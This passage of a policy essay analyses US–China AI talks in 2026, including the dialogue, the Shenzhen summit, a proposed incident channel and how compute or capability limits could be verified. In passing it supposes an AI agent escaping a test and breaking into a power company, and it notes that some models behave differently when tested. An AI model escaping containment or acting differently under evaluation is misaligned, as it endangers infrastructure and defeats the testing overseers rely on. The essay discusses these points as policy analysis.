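Talks with the United States are therefore a better test. When the Biden administration first raised AI risks, China gave it a "cold shoulder", according to a former administration official in ChinaTalk. Beijing resented the export controls. It became willing to talk after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that talking had little downside.

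The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* views the meeting more favorably, because it led to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons later that year. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

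Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's announcement didn't mention the dialogue's scope. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which is too vague to clarify the scope. On 1 June the People's Daily welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

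Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. They started after about four months, when officials held the first session during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, also handle tariffs. This makes it easy to trade safety promises for economic favours and may leave technical experts with little time.

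Days later Xi visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are nearly identical except for Trump's preferred name for the technology. The accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more.

| 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
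|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI, with no stated scope |
| September, Washington | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November; a channel for incidents | "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November; a channel for incidents |
| November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | More communication and coordination on AI risks; AI always under human control |

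Trump announced the guardrails the day after the summit, but nobody has explained what they are or when officials will negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). His promise is compatible with his attack on "globalist" rules if the guardrails bind only the two countries.

The account of a military agreement comes from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much weaker and would allow most of what the PLA has been buying. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi may well have agreed at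 the meeting, but China hasn't publicly committed to anything on military AI there.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place in any useful form. Nine days before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders discussed AI, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described a separate meeting of experts. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and an expiring tariff truce.

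### What an incident channel could do

The channel is the most useful measure the two governments have agreed on. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, the Americans would see an intrusion from China and might retaliate. A quick message from Beijing, with enough technical detail for the Americans to check, could prevent that.

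Researchers had discussed this idea before the governments took it up. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and others ran a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It isn't known whether the workshop influenced either government.

American companies have no general federal duty to disclose incidents, so Washington might not know about the next OpenAI break-in, and Beijing might learn of it from the news instead. The two sides would also have to agree on which incidents count as serious. China's intelligence services would be reluctant to explain an intrusion if doing so might expose one of their own operations.

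### How China answered the calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower progress in frontier AI. On the 15th, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that China had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry" and wanted stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He said no single country or company could find the solution alone, and again proposed seeking one through the UN. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in the remarks quoted by ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

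Chinese officials had reasons to be wary of Anthropic. On 14 May, while Xi and Trump were meeting in Beijing, the company published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use rented chips, distillation and gaps in the export controls to get within months of American models. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance pointed out the timing. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports that a commentary in Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. That accusation is easy to believe because Anthropic wants both slower frontier AI development and fewer chips for China.

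Beijing may also see less need to slow down. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Some Chinese scholars are closer to the Americans who worry about AI. Xiao argued in May that talk of an "AI race" gives developers incentives that conflict with safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Neither proposed a pause, and both wrote before Amodei and Altman spoke.

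### Would a slowdown help the country that is behind?

Whether China would gain from international limits on AI depends on what the limits apply to. The usual argument is that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind. Trump made a version of this argument in September, when he said China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI. The opposite argument is that limits would keep China behind, much as a treaty that froze nuclear arsenals would favour the countries with the most warheads.

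Suppose American models are six months ahead, which is within the range of current estimates.

| Limit | Effect on China's position |
|---|---|
| Only American companies pause, for six months | China catches up |
| Both countries stop on the same day | China stays six months behind |
| Both stop at the same level of capability | China catches up, then both wait |
| Neither trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | American companies probably hit the limit first; China's largest known run used about a fifth of that |
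| Neither adds computing power | China keeps its small share and its chip industry loses its market |

China is therefore likely to favor a ceiling on capability or training compute and oppose a freeze on chips. An American negotiator would probably prefer the reverse. Amodei's position reflects this, since he has warned that American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead.

China's willingness to accept limits also depends on how fast it expects AI to progress. If AI systems begin to speed up their own development, a six-month lead could quickly grow much larger, and a weaker country would be wise to accept a freeze even while behind. If progress stays gradual, China can hope to catch up as its chips improve, and a freeze would take away that chance. A government that considers AI governable will lean towards expecting gradual progress. But China would lose less than its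 rival from a cap on the most advanced models, because AI Plus depends mostly on using models that already exist.

### What each side would have to check

Neither government would trust a limit it couldn't verify. Verifying a limit on chips would require counting them, and nobody has a good count for China. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips exceeds the low end by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 80 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. China could declare its smuggled chips, but this would expose its suppliers. China would also have to reveal how many chips Huawei and SMIC can make.

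Training runs are harder to detect than chips. Epoch's figures imply that the 16,000 H100s for one such run need about 11 megawatts on average, little enough to hide inside a larger data centre. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, or split the work between sites. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their logs, and would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit in FLOP also weakens over time. If better methods halve the computation needed each year, after three years a developer could get eight times as much out of the same 10^26 FLOP.

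Tests would be the easiest place to start. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, but Chinese officials can't do this with Claude or GPT because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret. For unreleased models, each side would depend on the other's cooperation, and American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying them are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

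Each country could instead test its own models with agreed methods and exchange the results. This resembles both the mutual recognition in China's Action Plan and the exchange that Bessent expected in Shenzhen. It would work only if each government trusted the other's testers and the models behaved normally during tests. Some models already behave differently when they are tested.

China has said little that would settle these questions. None of the safety provisions that Concordia lists from the Action Plan would let one country inspect another's data centres. Chinese scientists who signed the Shanghai Consensus in 2025 endorsed verifiable limits, but they weren't speaking for the state. Cai supports exchanging incident reports and test methods if both sides do it, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into review systems that the United States alone had defined. She also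 warns against using safety to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers, a position that would rule out several of the checks above.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua, wants to build on the nuclear statement. He wants other nuclear powers to join it, and China and the United States to work out in detail how to assess and control the risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would need to agree on which uses are acceptable.

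### Sincere interest or a play for time?

Those who expect some cooperation mostly expect it to be narrow. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests joint or parallel crisis exercises, shared definitions of risk and exchanges on testing. In the United States, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called for the talks to begin with a common understanding instead of specific commitments. It responded to the limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and argued that the two countries share an interest, since a criminal with a powerful model could attack either. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in May as a sign of how fast the risks were growing.

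In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He would combine narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva meeting is good evidence for his view, because the Chinese delegation came to talk about chips. The atmosphere in Shenzhen is also good evidence, because Xi broke decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport just after Washington had restricted rented chips. Alicia Garcia-Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

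Yet Xi didn't suspend the AI talks over the new chip rule. He called for closer coordination three days after Washington issued it, while his ministries were condemning it. China also accepted the nuclear statement in 2024 without getting any relief from the controls. But it gave up little by doing so, because it is unlikely to have wanted AI to launch its nuclear weapons. The statement is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit that harmed its interests.

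The Carnegie Endowment discusses a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Washington couldn't recall chips already delivered if China later abandoned those commitments. The deal may also have little to offer Beijing. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip China may buy, and the Chinese government has been holding back imports. Washington would have to offer Blackwell chips or renewed access to foreign data centres, but it has just moved in the other direction.

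Each government also uses safety arguments to defend its own position, though its concern may still be sincere. In a November interview, Bessent praised the military agreement but also said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials present open models and training places for poor countries as part of responsible governance, and both increase China's influence.

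The incident channel could provide the first evidence of Beijing's intentions that requires it to give something up. Beijing can repeat that AI must stay under human control without making any sacrifice. But if a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and Beijing warned Washington before anyone else had noticed, it would be giving up secrecy and admitting a failure for the sake of safety.
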